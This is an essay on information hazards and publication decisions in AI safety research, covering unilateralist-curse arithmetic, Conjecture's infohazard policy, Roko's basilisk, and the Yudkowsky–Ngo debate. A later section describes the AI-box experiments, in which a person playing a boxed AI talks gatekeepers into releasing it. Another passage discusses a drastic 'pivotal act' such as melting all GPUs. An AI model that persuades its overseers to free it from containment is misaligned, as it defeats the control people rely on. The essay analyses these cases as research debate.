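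Paper counts are a rough measure of whether researchers work on defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds 189 papers on attacks and 90 on defences at security venues, compared with 332 and 297 at AI venues. Two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, published more papers on defences than on attacks. The roughly two-to-one ratio of attack to defence papers in security is awkward for advocates of openness, because AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments from that field. But the count may miss a lot of defensive work, since a company can fix a flaw without writing a paper about it.

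Researchers don't always seem to withhold material out of caution. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, half of which withheld their code or prompts. Only 12 of those 27 papers acknowledged that the work could also be used for harm, compared with 19 of the 27 that released theirs. Only four papers in each group took a specific protective step, such as reporting a flaw or giving defenders advice about language models. Withheld code is therefore poor evidence that anyone weighed the danger, and the same may be true of a passage missing from a transcript.

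### The call to stop publishing

Safety researchers also benefit from one another's publications, and the 2024 argument on LessWrong was largely about how much they benefit. It began when Tamsin Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, urged people to share such work only privately with trusted alignment researchers.

Leake's main argument is that alignment researchers are in a race to learn how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, before somebody builds one that isn't aligned. Far more people and money go into making AI more capable, and almost any useful idea about AI can help that work too. So an idea has to help alignment more than it helps capabilities, and Leake thinks such ideas are very rare.

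Leake also rejects the excuse that an idea is already public. Ideas spread gradually, and most people haven't noticed most of what is available to them, so repeating a known idea can still do harm. This argument applies Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard to a whole field.

One critic replied that people can't do their best thinking "under the conditions of paranoid secrecy". Another asked how newcomers could establish themselves as researchers if they never published anything.

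The best reply was that alignment researchers often need outside criticism more than capabilities researchers do. An engineer who wants to make a model more capable can change something, train the model and see whether its score improves. Many alignment ideas, such as a theory of how an AI might deceive its developers, have no comparable test, so researchers working on them can more easily go wrong without noticing.

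A commenter also assumed that at least ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safe, and that the two groups are equally good. On those assumptions, if every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, that work would speed up by less than 10%. But if not publishing made safety researchers half as productive, safety work would slow down by 50%.

These figures make it hard to believe that safety research as a whole does more harm than good, unless safety researchers have unusually good ideas about capabilities. But the commenter assumed the 50%, and an average is a poor guide to any individual idea, since a safety researcher could publish nineteen harmless papers and one harmful one.

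Leake later took a position much easier to accept than the title, explaining in a comment that the post was meant to make people weigh whether to publish, because many do so by default and may overestimate the benefits.

Many of the objections also apply less strongly to redaction than to silence. An editor who cuts one paragraph from a long debate still leaves plenty for critics to criticise and newcomers to learn from. But the dangerous part may also be the useful part. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* discusses this problem at ARC Evals, a group that tested what AI models could do and later became METR. The post argues that sharing the results of these tests makes society much better at handling AI risks, but acknowledges that the results can be hard to separate from small improvements in the design of AI agents.

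### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an editor has to decide about one paragraph. A simple test is to redact it if

p × H × (1 − a) > B

where p is the chance that someone misuses the idea, H is the harm if they do, a is the chance that others will publish it soon anyway, and B is the benefit of leaving it in. H and B have to be in the same units.

Let p = 0.02, H = 1000 and B = 10. The decision then depends on a:

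| Chance that others publish soon (a) | Expected harm, p × H × (1 − a) | Decision when B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | Publish |
| 0.5 | 10 | Either |
| 0.2 | 16 | Redact |
| 0 | 20 | Redact |

The last row shows the effect of Shevlane and Dafoe's advice. If the editor ignores the chance that other researchers will publish, a is zero and the expected harm is 20. The editor should then redact the paragraph even if there is a 70% chance that someone else is about to publish the idea. People who agree about everything else can reach opposite decisions because they disagree about whether to include a.

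The test is also very sensitive to p, the chance of misuse. When a is 0.7, the editor should publish if p is 2% but redact if it is 4%. Hardly anyone can tell those two chances apart by reading a paragraph, so a precise answer would be misleading.

If the possible harm H is human extinction, B should also be larger for an idea that helps people align AI, because the idea makes the same catastrophe less likely. An editor who counts extinction only as a harm of publishing will redact far too much, because even a tiny p will seem to justify cutting almost anything, which is roughly where Leake's argument leads.

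### Whose opinion of the danger counts?

Editors and speakers may disagree about whether an idea is dangerous. According to *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, an EA Forum post, senior biosecurity professionals disagree about what is safe to share. They also find it hard to tell junior colleagues whether something is safe, because answering could spread dangerous information.

The LessWrong post *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* proposes that if another researcher tells you something they consider an exfohazard, you shouldn't pass it on, even if you think they are wrong. An exfohazard is information that is safe for an individual to know but dangerous if it becomes widely known. The post's main example is an insight into how to make AI more capable.

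The post argues that some researchers understand the risks of AI better than others, but nobody knows which ones. If everyone repeats whatever they personally consider harmless, either somebody will eventually leak something dangerous, or researchers will stop confiding in anyone who doesn't agree with them.

A rule like this could easily become absurd. The post gives the example of a stranger in the street who says that birds are an exfohazard and that you must never mention them again. It therefore exempts anything you already knew or later discovered for yourself, so you can listen to the stranger and still talk about birds. More usefully, a researcher can tell you a secret without making you any more likely to spread it.

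Commenters disagreed about the post's one-sentence version of the rule. One asked what would happen if Alice told him about her research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it was dangerous. He took the rule to mean that Bob's opinion would stop him from discussing Alice's work, which he called "a terrible policy". Another commenter replied that only Alice's opinion mattered, because she had told him about the research. The post's author agreed and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The first commenter then conceded the point and offered a clearer version.

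The new version has a time limit. If someone tells you about an idea they think is dangerous, you have to keep quiet until you would have learned it without them. Another comment similarly suggested that if you would have found the idea yourself a week later, the other person could ask for only a week's silence. The commenter was unsure how well this would work in practice.

On a literal reading of the new version, you may also speak about an idea once you would have read it in somebody else's paper. Other people's publications therefore affect when you may speak, although Shevlane and Dafoe would not consider them when deciding whether to publish. The two positions are compatible, because a duty to keep a colleague's secret can end before it is wise to publish the idea.

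Another commenter thought the rule was just the ordinary one for keeping secrets. The author replied that people treat a personal secret as belonging to whoever told them, but they may treat a claim about danger as a question of fact. A listener who thinks the claim is false might then feel free to repeat the secret, so the rule is worth stating.

Under the rule, a transcript editor needs more than the speaker's consent to publish an idea, because the speaker may have heard it in confidence from someone who would object. In an anonymous chat like Yudkowsky's, the editor can't ask the speaker where an idea came from.

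The rule also makes false alarms harder to correct. The post's example of forbidden sharing is an article arguing that the supposed hazard is irrelevant to alignment. If the person who raised the alarm is wrong, people who heard about the hazard only from that person can't correct the mistake in public. They can still argue about it in private, but fewer people can help.

A formal review could involve more people without making the idea public. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a committee that would normally include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert. They would record who might misuse the material and in what way, how likely and serious the harm is, whether a partial release would be enough, how widely to share the material, and when to reconsider. A public log would list the committee members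 and the kind of material they had withheld. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, with at least half of its members new.

Some organisations already have their own rules, and the AI company Conjecture has published its internal policy. Navaie's full procedure would be excessive for one remark in a chat, but an editor could easily adopt its date for reconsidering the decision. The form has questions about p and H from the illustration but no separate question about B or a, so a committee could complete it without considering what researchers would lose or whether the idea was about to appear elsewhere.

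### Does cutting the passage work?

The last premise is that cutting an idea keeps it from the people who would misuse it. A well-known test came in July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a powerful future AI might have a reason to punish people who had imagined it but hadn't helped to create it. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it was supposed to put people at risk.

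*Roko's basilisk*, a reference article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the deletion of a LessWrong post in which Roko argued that a future AI might punish people for what they had done in the past. Other users generally rejected the argument, objecting that once such an AI existed, it would gain nothing from the punishment. Yudkowsky, who had founded LessWrong, called Roko an idiot in a comment written partly in capital letters. He then deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject for several years.

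The ban made the argument famous. Critics on other sites assumed that Yudkowsky had deleted it because LessWrong users believed it, and the ban kept users from explaining on LessWrong that most of them didn't. For several years, the main source on the affair was RationalWiki, whose editors had trouble following the argument and thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI when he was attacking them. By 2014, the basilisk had appeared in the webcomic *xkcd* and in *Slate*, which called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

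Yudkowsky later wrote that he had yelled at Roko "very foolishly". He said he had never believed Roko's version of the argument, but had worried that somebody might find a variant that worked. He saw no reason to leave the post up because he thought reading about such ideas could do nobody any good.

In the illustration, this amounts to setting B at zero. The test then favours a cut however small p is, as long as it isn't zero. But the test assumes that the cut prevents all the expected harm. If the cut prevents only a fraction e, the editor should compare p × H × (1 − a) × e with B. When a is 0.2, the expected harm is 16 and the benefit is 10, so the cut is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 62.5% of the harm. For the basilisk, e was probably negative, because the ban brought the argument to many people who would otherwise never have seen it.

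Cuts can sometimes work. Yudkowsky drew attention to a post with an angry comment, then removed it after people had already read it. Editing a transcript before publication hides a passage much more easily, because most readers have never seen it and don't know what to look for. The evidence also overrepresents failed attempts at secrecy, which may become famous, because successful ones leave nothing to discuss. The reference article describes the affair as an isolated and unusual event that probably doesn't support any strong conclusion.

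Still, the affair suggests how to word a redaction notice. "Paragraph removed" shows readers where the cut is and gives them less reason to go looking for the missing idea than "We removed an idea too dangerous to print", which challenges them to work it out. Bostrom similarly advises that the best response to a hazard is often to carry on as if it didn't exist.

An editor may also have options besides printing an idea or deleting it. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* suggests rewording information to make it harder to misuse, or showing it only to selected people. Sharing it privately is safer than printing it, but a commenter on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* doubts that any forum could keep out a determined government. If the commenter is right, a members-only section might hide the idea from ordinary readers but not from some of the most dangerous ones.

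An editor who can't decide whether to publish an idea has a good reason to cut it first. As Wasil and colleagues point out, nobody can take back information after releasing it, but they can always release it later. Cutting first only helps if someone keeps the full text and returns to it, for instance when another group publishes the same idea. Even then, the paragraph may appear after the people who could have corrected it have moved on to another argument.

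## Who can block publication

An editor can cut a passage and reconsider it later only if the decision belongs to the editor. But a conversation has at least two authors, and often a host, who may disagree about whether to publish it, so they need a decision rule. The loosest rule lets any participant publish, while the strictest requires everyone to agree, which gives each participant a veto. In between, a majority may decide, or the host may decide alone, much as Yudkowsky left the publication of his 2021 chat to MIRI's discretion.

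The choice matters even when everyone is careful and well-meaning, because each rule favours a different kind of mistake.

### The most optimistic person decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery might help people build a terrible weapon or defend against one. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

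Even a well-meaning and careful scientist can publish something harmful, because everyone in a group estimates the value of publishing with some error. If publishing would do more harm than good, most people will probably see that, but somebody may overestimate the benefits enough to go ahead. When anyone can act alone, the person with the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose estimate is badly wrong. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse and compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

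If each of N people independently mistakes a harmful text for a good one with probability p, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here 1 − p is the chance that one person judges correctly, and (1 − p)^N is the chance that they all do.

Giving each person a veto reverses the error. When a text needs everyone's approval, the person with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the formula gives the chance that somebody blocks a good text. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr has to stay.

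### Five people and one text

Suppose five people each judge whether publishing a text would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not the text is harmful, and their mistakes are independent.

| Decision rule | Chance that a harmful text appears | Chance that a good text stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Any participant may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| The host decides alone | 10% | 10% |
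| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The 41% is 1 − 0.9^5. A majority is wrong only if at least three of the five people are, which is much less likely.

With these numbers, a majority vote is more than ten times as reliable as a single host. The host is at least as likely to be too cautious as too bold, so letting the host decide doesn't push the group in either direction. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point with a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest person decides. This removes the unilateralist's curse but gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement.

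The fixed 10% is a simplification, because people misjudge borderline texts more often than terrible ones. In the paper's model, each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If any one of five people can publish a text, it appears about 58% of the time when its true value is −1, but less than 1% of the time when its true value is −3. So the texts published because of the curse are mostly moderately harmful. This is only mildly reassuring for information hazards, where even senior experts disagree and the errors may be large.

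### When people make the same mistake

Five colleagues who have read the same papers and trust the same people will often make the same mistakes. Suppose all five adopt one person's opinion half the time and judge independently the other half. If any of them may publish, a harmful text appears about 25% of the time, compared with 41% if they always judged independently, so the curse is weaker. But a majority now approves it 5.4% of the time instead of 0.9%. If the five always thought alike, every rule would give the same 10%.

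Discussion before a vote can therefore correct individual mistakes, but it can also spread one person's mistake to everyone else. A host who asked for private verdicts before the discussion would at least know how many people had reached their opinion on their own.

The two kinds of error may also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a text is as likely to be harmful as good before review, and four of the five people approve it while one objects. One person has made a mistake if the text is good, and four have if it is harmful. If their mistakes are independent, as originally assumed, the text is 729 times as likely to be good as harmful. A lone objection should therefore block it only if publishing a harmful text is more than 729 times as bad as losing a good one. If two people object, the ratio falls to 9.

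| How much worse it is to publish a harmful text than to lose a good one | Best rule for five people |
|---|---|
| Less than 9 times | A majority must approve |
| Between 9 and 729 times | Four of the five must approve |
| More than 729 times | All five must approve |

Instructions for making a pandemic virus could easily justify the last rule, but few remarks in a debate between researchers could. The figure of 729 depends heavily on each person judging independently. If the four people who approve are all relying on one colleague's assurance, the group has made only two independent judgements, one for publication and one against, and the odds are even.

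### Should a lone objector give way?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone, or block something alone, should hold back often enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. A very rational person could do this without consulting anyone. A veto changes the outcome only when everyone else approves, so its holder should imagine that everyone else approves and ask whether the objection still seems right.

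The same reasoning makes a would-be publisher more cautious. In one version of the model, where the typical error in estimating the benefit is 1, two people who can each act alone should do so only if they estimate the benefit to be above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every group, since people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously.

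Bostrom and colleagues admit that most people can't do this calculation, so they also suggest simpler norms. People can follow an existing institution's rules, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go and act on the result. Under the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought," they can still believe that the majority is wrong.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, is the obvious objection to the principle Bostrom and colleagues propose. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judging by history, it is not clear that their principle would have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as a reason to reject their conclusion.

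They reply that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the others, and that past scholars were often too deferential for other reasons. They also suggest that the vote could include people who couldn't have leaked the papers but had an interest in reading them.

This last reply is useful for published conversations, because a transcript is most likely to embarrass its participants, while readers get much of the benefit. Participants may therefore vote against publishing even if none of them misjudges the danger. I think the case for conformity is strong when the risk is to outsiders, and much weaker when it is to the voters' reputations.

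### Conjecture's rule for releasing ideas

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) combines unanimity with a vote by outsiders. It covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, and explicitly excludes information that would only hurt the company's image. Staff may share secret projects only with people on a written list, private projects only with members of named groups, and public projects with anyone.

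The company's argument for keeping the lists short uses the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all 30 will.

Making a new project secret is much easier than releasing it. Anyone can ask for a new project to start as a secret, and the default is to accept. To move a project from secret to private, every project member must agree, and so must Connor, the head of the company, whom the policy names as "infohazard coordinator". To make a private project public, every member must agree, and the members must also consult trusted outsiders and win "a strong majority of approval".

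If each member has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, three members will block a good release 27% of the time, and ten members 65% of the time. A commenter on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* on LessWrong described this problem without the numbers, saying that the more people at the company know a secret, the harder it becomes to share it with everyone else there. The commenter wanted a rule that became stricter more slowly as the group grew.

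The outsiders are probably most useful as a check on mistakes that colleagues share. Conjecture said it was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, and was still asking people to take part. None would have been judging his own project, but all four belonged to the same small field and had already given feedback on the policy, so they might well have shared some of the company's blind spots.

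Another commenter, from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, objected that consensus is a poor way to run anything that has to move fast. The commenter suggested giving one person the decision or, failing that, letting colleagues veto that person's decision only if enough of them agreed.

The same commenter expected consultation with outsiders to take months, while the company had planned for days, and suggested that the outsiders promise in advance to answer within, say, a month. The coordinator could cause delays too, so the commenter proposed deadlines of a few hours for simple questions about sharing and five working days for a first opinion on changing a project's level. A coordinator who alone knew every secret would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with.

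Conjecture handles the lone objector well. If a team unanimously wants to tell somebody a secret, the coordinator can still refuse, but is supposed to do so only on the basis of private information. This is the right exception to the argument that a lone objector should give way, because colleagues' approval is poor evidence against a fact that none of them knew.

It is unclear whether the policy is still in force. The original text, dated 29 July 2022, was still on the company's website in August 2026, but a company can leave an old policy online after it has stopped following it. Another version on the site, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the release rules but drops the list of possible outsiders and identifies the coordinator's successors by job title instead of by name. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, the founder whom both versions name as coordinator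 stopped leading the company in 2026.

### Dialogues between two people

When two people disagree about publishing a dialogue, neither can outvote the other. Unless a third person decides, they have to accept a higher risk of either publishing harmful dialogues or withholding good ones. If each person independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a dialogue, a harmful one has a 19% chance of being published when either person may publish it, and a good one has a 19% chance of being withheld when both must agree.

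On the EA Forum, any participant in a dialogue can publish it once it is finished, and the post then lists all participants as co-authors. A participant's name can therefore appear on a post they wanted to keep private.

On LessWrong, *Announcing Dialogues* advises partners to write a few rounds, check in with each other and then agree to publish, but it presents this as good practice and doesn't describe any software that enforces it. Most people on the EA Forum would presumably ask first too, so the difference between the two sites may be smaller than it looks, except when one person doesn't ask.

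Under a 2018 LessWrong proposal, two people who had argued would write a brief summary of their progress and remaining disagreements, and both would have to endorse it. But in an early case, one person posted a summary before his partner had seen it, because he thought asking permission might be enough of a nuisance to disrupt the process. The partner was glad to have the summary, although he would have described his own position differently. He said he might have minded more if he had cared more about the subject or the summary had misrepresented him more seriously.

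The proposer was more worried that nobody would try the method than that people would summarise each other badly, and so agreed to make endorsement optional for the time being. Optional endorsement may be reasonable for a friendly exchange, where the partner can correct the summary in the comments, but it would be a poor rule for a hostile one, where a correction may never reach the people who read the original summary.

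### What an interviewee can change or refuse

Charity funders have published unusually clear rules for notes of their conversations. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, used a standard email that let people change the notes, keep parts confidential or refuse publication entirely. GiveWell explained in the email that it didn't want to discourage people from speaking frankly.

Good Ventures' *Notes from Key Conversations* offers the same three powers and gives the same reason. Everyone the foundation speaks to reviews and approves the notes before they are published. Good Ventures worked closely with GiveWell and also helped write the standard email.

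Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of the two organisations' partnership and is now called Coefficient Giving, set a higher bar for publication in 2016. It said it would post notes when it thought they would be interesting or helpful and the interviewee was comfortable with publication. Its staff tended not to publish notes of conversations with close contacts, which were sometimes sensitive and usually relied on a lot of shared context. Interviewees could still refuse publication, but the funder would often decide against it first.

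Bostrom and colleagues modelled vetoes on the assumption that everyone is judging the same thing, the common good. An interviewee who blocks publication of a frank remark about an employer may instead be judging only the risk to their own job, and may be completely right about it. Calling that veto an error would be odd, even if readers would have benefited from the remark.

The veto also seems to have blocked few notes. In 2012, GiveWell reported that the vast majority of its conversations led to public notes, though by then its staff were writing the notes with approval in mind. SoGive, another group that assesses charities, similarly considered leaving out sensitive details, as well as sending each charity a draft, when deciding whether to publish more of its call notes.

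GiveWell's *Notes from Research Conversations* states that the people involved approved every set of notes in its database. Some notes were edited after the conversation to correct errors, remove confidential information or add new information, so they may include things nobody said during the call. In October 2023, GiveWell announced that it would publish full notes less often because its pages on grants and programmes now explained most of its reasoning. It would still cite the conversations on those pages.

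### The late veto

The people who told GiveWell that they felt ambushed had received a late request. A late veto instead surprises the person who has already worked toward publication. *Announcing Dialogues* notes that many people find a dialogue worth their time only if they can publish it. One user in the comments offered to set aside five to ten hours for a good one. If their partner then refused to publish, most of that work would be wasted.

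A late veto also gives its holder a strong bargaining position. Suppose a researcher spends eight hours on a dialogue that she expects to be worth ten hours of her time. Her partner then agrees to publish only if she cuts her best objection, which would reduce the dialogue's value to five hours. She would never have spent eight hours on that version, but she can't get them back, so she accepts rather than publish nothing. An AI company that must approve an outside evaluator's report may have the same advantage once the evaluator has spent months on it.

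Concessions make the problem worse. One participant sometimes admits a weakness in their own argument because a second has just admitted one. If the second later insists on cutting only their own admission, the published exchange shows the first conceding for no apparent reason. The first participant can refuse the cut, but the second can then block the whole text.

Setting terms beforehand solves part of this problem. After GiveWell began asking before each call, no more interviewees were taken aback, because anyone who was uncomfortable could say so in advance. But interviewees could still refuse publication after a member of staff had written up the notes. GiveWell knowingly accepted this risk of wasted work in return for frankness.

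Other terms can reduce the risk itself. A deadline helps, as in the study by Field and colleagues, where participants could withdraw only until the interviewers had anonymised the transcript. Participants can also agree to allow vetoes only for certain reasons, such as confidential facts or dangerous ideas, so that nobody can block a text because they lost the argument. This is hard to enforce, because someone who lost the argument may falsely claim that details are confidential.

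Publishing in stages avoids the need to investigate anyone's motives. *Announcing Dialogues* suggests releasing a dialogue after three or four substantial exchanges and adding further replies later. It recommends this mainly to keep dialogues short and to find out whether readers like them, but it also means that a participant who changes their mind can hold back only the latest part.

No agreement made at the start can remove the problem completely, because people are agreeing to publish things they haven't yet said. An interviewee who is doing the interviewer a favour should probably keep a full veto until the notes are published, since the interviewer can plan for a refusal. Two researchers who each give up a weekend for a public debate have more reason to give up a full veto and keep only the right to remove specific confidential or dangerous details, with each cut marked.

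## What readers lose when part of an argument is withheld

Marking a cut shows readers where something is missing, but they still can't judge an argument that depended on the missing material. People who want research debates published in full make several claims about why this matters.

### The case for open debate

The most familiar claim is that outsiders find errors. In the second session of their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed which parts of a cat's brain search for ways to catch a mouse. Yudkowsky admitted that he was rusty on neuroanatomy, and Ngo didn't know enough to check him, so they moved on. A neuroscientist who reads the transcript could probably settle the point in a sentence, but wouldn't have known about it if they had published only their conclusions.

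Open debate also lets readers see why someone changed their mind, and by how much. In the first session, Ngo suggested that following rules is a fairly natural way for minds to operate. Yudkowsky replied that a rulebook good enough for a complicated world would need an unmanageable number of rules. By the end of the session, Ngo accepted this and called his original claim "far too general". But he hadn't given up on training an AI to be obedient, and the two men planned to return to that question. A report saying only that Ngo had conceded the point about rules would have made it sound like a much bigger defeat.

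Another claim is that nobody should have to defer to an argument they can't inspect. If a conclusion depends on something hidden, a reader can either trust the speaker or set the conclusion aside. Trusting an expert is often sensible, but it can't settle a dispute between experts, because readers who trust Yudkowsky and readers who trust Ngo will still disagree.

Sometimes an argument is missing because the speaker can't explain it. Yudkowsky said he'd had little success explaining the theory behind his view of intelligence, and that people might need homework exercises to grasp it. He asked Ngo to accept that anyone without the theory would imagine an AI's abilities to be more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance could also cause the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Ngo could answer because Yudkowsky had at least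 stated the general form of the argument.

Selective publication can give a false picture of what a field believes, even when every published record is accurate. Suppose established organisations hold 100 private debates with their critics, and each side wins 50. If the organisations block publication of 60% of the debates they lose and the critics block 20% of theirs, readers will see 40 debates that the organisations won and 20 that the critics won. An evenly divided field will seem to lean two to one towards the organisations, and checking the 60 transcripts one at a time would not reveal this.

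### "Melt all GPUs"

Near the start of the debate, Yudkowsky argued that one of the first groups to build AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic that would prevent the world's destruction. Even in the best case, he expected the period when only a few groups had AGI to last between three months and two years. After that, he thought, too many groups would have it, and one of them would destroy the world by making its system too powerful.

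He said that every act powerful enough is outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider politically acceptable. His example was building self-replicating nanomachines and using them only to melt all GPUs, the chips that run most modern AI. He wasn't proposing this, because machines operating in the open world would need a huge amount of alignment work. He had a different act in mind, which he didn't name but said was easier to align and also politically unacceptable.

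The stand-in gives readers an idea of how powerful and shocking the act would have to be, and Yudkowsky can tell anyone who is outraged that he doesn't plan to do it. But readers can test only some of his claims.

| Yudkowsky's claim | Can a reader test it? |
|---|---|
| Even in the best case, too many groups will have AGI within about two years of the first | Partly, by looking at how quickly AI developers catch up with one another |
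| Melting all GPUs would be powerful enough | Yes, by asking how soon other groups could replace the chips |
| The nanomachines would need a huge amount of alignment work | Yes, by considering what they would have to do |
| No act that is powerful enough is politically acceptable | Only by finding a counterexample |
| The undisclosed act is powerful enough | No |
| The undisclosed act is easier to align than melting GPUs | No |
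| The undisclosed act is politically unacceptable | No |

One of the untestable claims mattered within minutes, even though Yudkowsky's main argument was that alignment is hard. Ngo suggested using AI to make faster progress on alignment. Yudkowsky answered that this would require extreme levels of alignment, so performing some other pivotal act first would be more sensible. Ngo called this a crux, meaning a point on which their larger disagreement depended.

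Readers can judge half of that comparison, how dangerous it is to ask an AI for alignment research. For the other half, they know only the stand-in, which Yudkowsky says is not the easiest act to align. He does give a hint by saying he hoped that people could limit a superintelligence to "engineering nanosystems", which he considered less dangerous than having it write AI code or model human psychology in detail. That lets readers compare broad kinds of work, but not the two plans.

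The secrecy also made the debate uneven. When Ngo described weaker and safer AIs, Yudkowsky kept asking what pivotal act they could perform. This was a fair question, but Ngo couldn't examine Yudkowsky's preferred act in the same way. Ngo ended the session by saying he should think more about acts he'd be "willing to specifically defend".

Even a good objection to the stand-in may not apply to the real plan. A reader on LessWrong later suggested that the nearest authorities would arrest the team and seize its AGI as soon as the chips melted. Yudkowsky replied that nanomachines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. He also admitted that he didn't see how the world would realistically get into that position. His reply about threats depends on what the nanomachines can do, and the undisclosed act might not protect its team in the same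 way. Readers were left asking him whether that act had similar political problems.

The plan never entered the record, so leaving it out doesn't count as redaction, as with Sutskever's remark in his podcast interview. MIRI's editing note was therefore accurate, but readers who rely on it to find out what is missing won't learn about the plan. People who read only Ngo's summary of the session won't learn about it either, because the summary mentions only "some pivotal act".

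Later in the session, Yudkowsky withheld ideas about clever ways to build AGI for a different reason. He said he was "reluctant to speculate more in print" and that anyone really clever would keep quiet too. But he gave a public reason for part of his view. Users could run MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, with a deeper search, but they couldn't do the same with GPT-3, and he expected the system that kills us to be adjustable in the same way as MuZero. Readers can assess this reasoning without knowing his private ideas about AGI.

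When Ngo asked about unpublished work Yudkowsky was doing with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Yudkowsky kept it out of their debate so that other people could still follow the conversation.

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to settle another argument with a game. Some people thought they could control a dangerous AI by keeping it in a "box", sealed hardware that could only exchange text with its makers. Yudkowsky thought the AI would persuade somebody to release it.

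Yudkowsky played the AI, and an opponent played the gatekeeper, who could resolve beforehand never to let it out. They had to talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if the AI was not let out. On a web page about the game, Yudkowsky lists a test in March with Nathan Russell, for $10, and one in July with David McFadzean, for $20, and both men let the AI out.

Under the AI-box rules, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's main reason, given in the mailing-list email *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), was that he didn't want people to read the transcript and say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He thought that if they didn't know what happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He also wrote, presumably as a joke, that he didn't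 want anyone else to know "the human root password". According to the web page, secrecy also saves the players from embarrassment over trickery or stubbornness.

The main reason for keeping the transcript secret has some merit. An argument that Yudkowsky adapted to one gatekeeper over several hours might look feeble to everyone else, and they might wrongly conclude that no argument would work on them. But if a gatekeeper gave in because he was tired, or because he wanted to publicise the dangers of AI, readers would be right to say that the test proved little, and secrecy prevents that criticism too.

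A critic on LessWrong complained that without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether the experiment is good. For example, the gatekeeper has to stay engaged for the agreed time, so the person playing the AI might win by being so abusive or long-winded that the gatekeeper wants to leave. A defender replied that people had repeated the experiment several times and probably hadn't conspired to fake the results. The critic answered that secrecy could hide flaws as well as fakery, and that outsiders shouldn't have to guess each possible flaw and ask about it.

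The critic seems to have the better argument. More successes make fraud less likely, but a flaw in the rules could affect every game played under them. The players in the 2002 tests had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote the detailed rules afterwards. He says he had voluntarily followed the AI player's rules, which forbid real bribes and threats, and wishes he had specified the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

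Even the time limit could mislead people. Hal Finney, another subscriber to the mailing list, was amazed that people with firm commitments had changed their minds in two hours. Yudkowsky told him that the July test had lasted about four hours. The longer time makes the result a little less surprising without revealing the method, so a rule that allows players to reveal only the outcome hides more than it needs to.

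If the players reported honestly, the announced results show that Yudkowsky talked two people into doing something they had expected to refuse. This is a good reply to the claim that a gatekeeper can always just say no. The results can't show why the gatekeepers gave in, how often others would, or whether a real AI would succeed. Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The announced results are also incomplete. The web page still says that the test has taken place twice, but in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky mentions three more. He won the first of these and lost the other two. People who read only the web page therefore see two wins out of two, when his full record was three out of five. The later opponents had offered thousands of dollars and seemed to him more curious than convinced, so the five tests don't give a success rate for any one kind of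 gatekeeper.

Readers could have learned more without seeing the private conversations. The web page recommends announcing each test and its stakes in public beforehand, and having the loser report the result. Doing this every time would let readers count the tests. Finney suggested that other people could question the gatekeeper in public before the test and give him reasons to keep the AI in the box. A transcript of this would show how committed the gatekeeper was without revealing Yudkowsky's method.

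### Summaries of private debates

A summary can give readers some of the reasoning in a private conversation. The LessWrong user Raemon published *Partial summary of debate with Benquo and Jessicata* after nine people had argued for a couple of months about honesty and criticism on the site. They argued in public comments, emails, shared documents, meetings and a private draft on LessWrong. Raemon chose the parts that seemed most important to him and quoted many of them at length.

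According to the summary, the discussion persuaded Raemon that private channels make collusion easier, but readers get little of the reason. In the comments, Raemon added that Benquo had raised the concern, and that one of Raemon's own early emails had given Benquo cause for it. He had written privately, but no more frankly than he would have in public.

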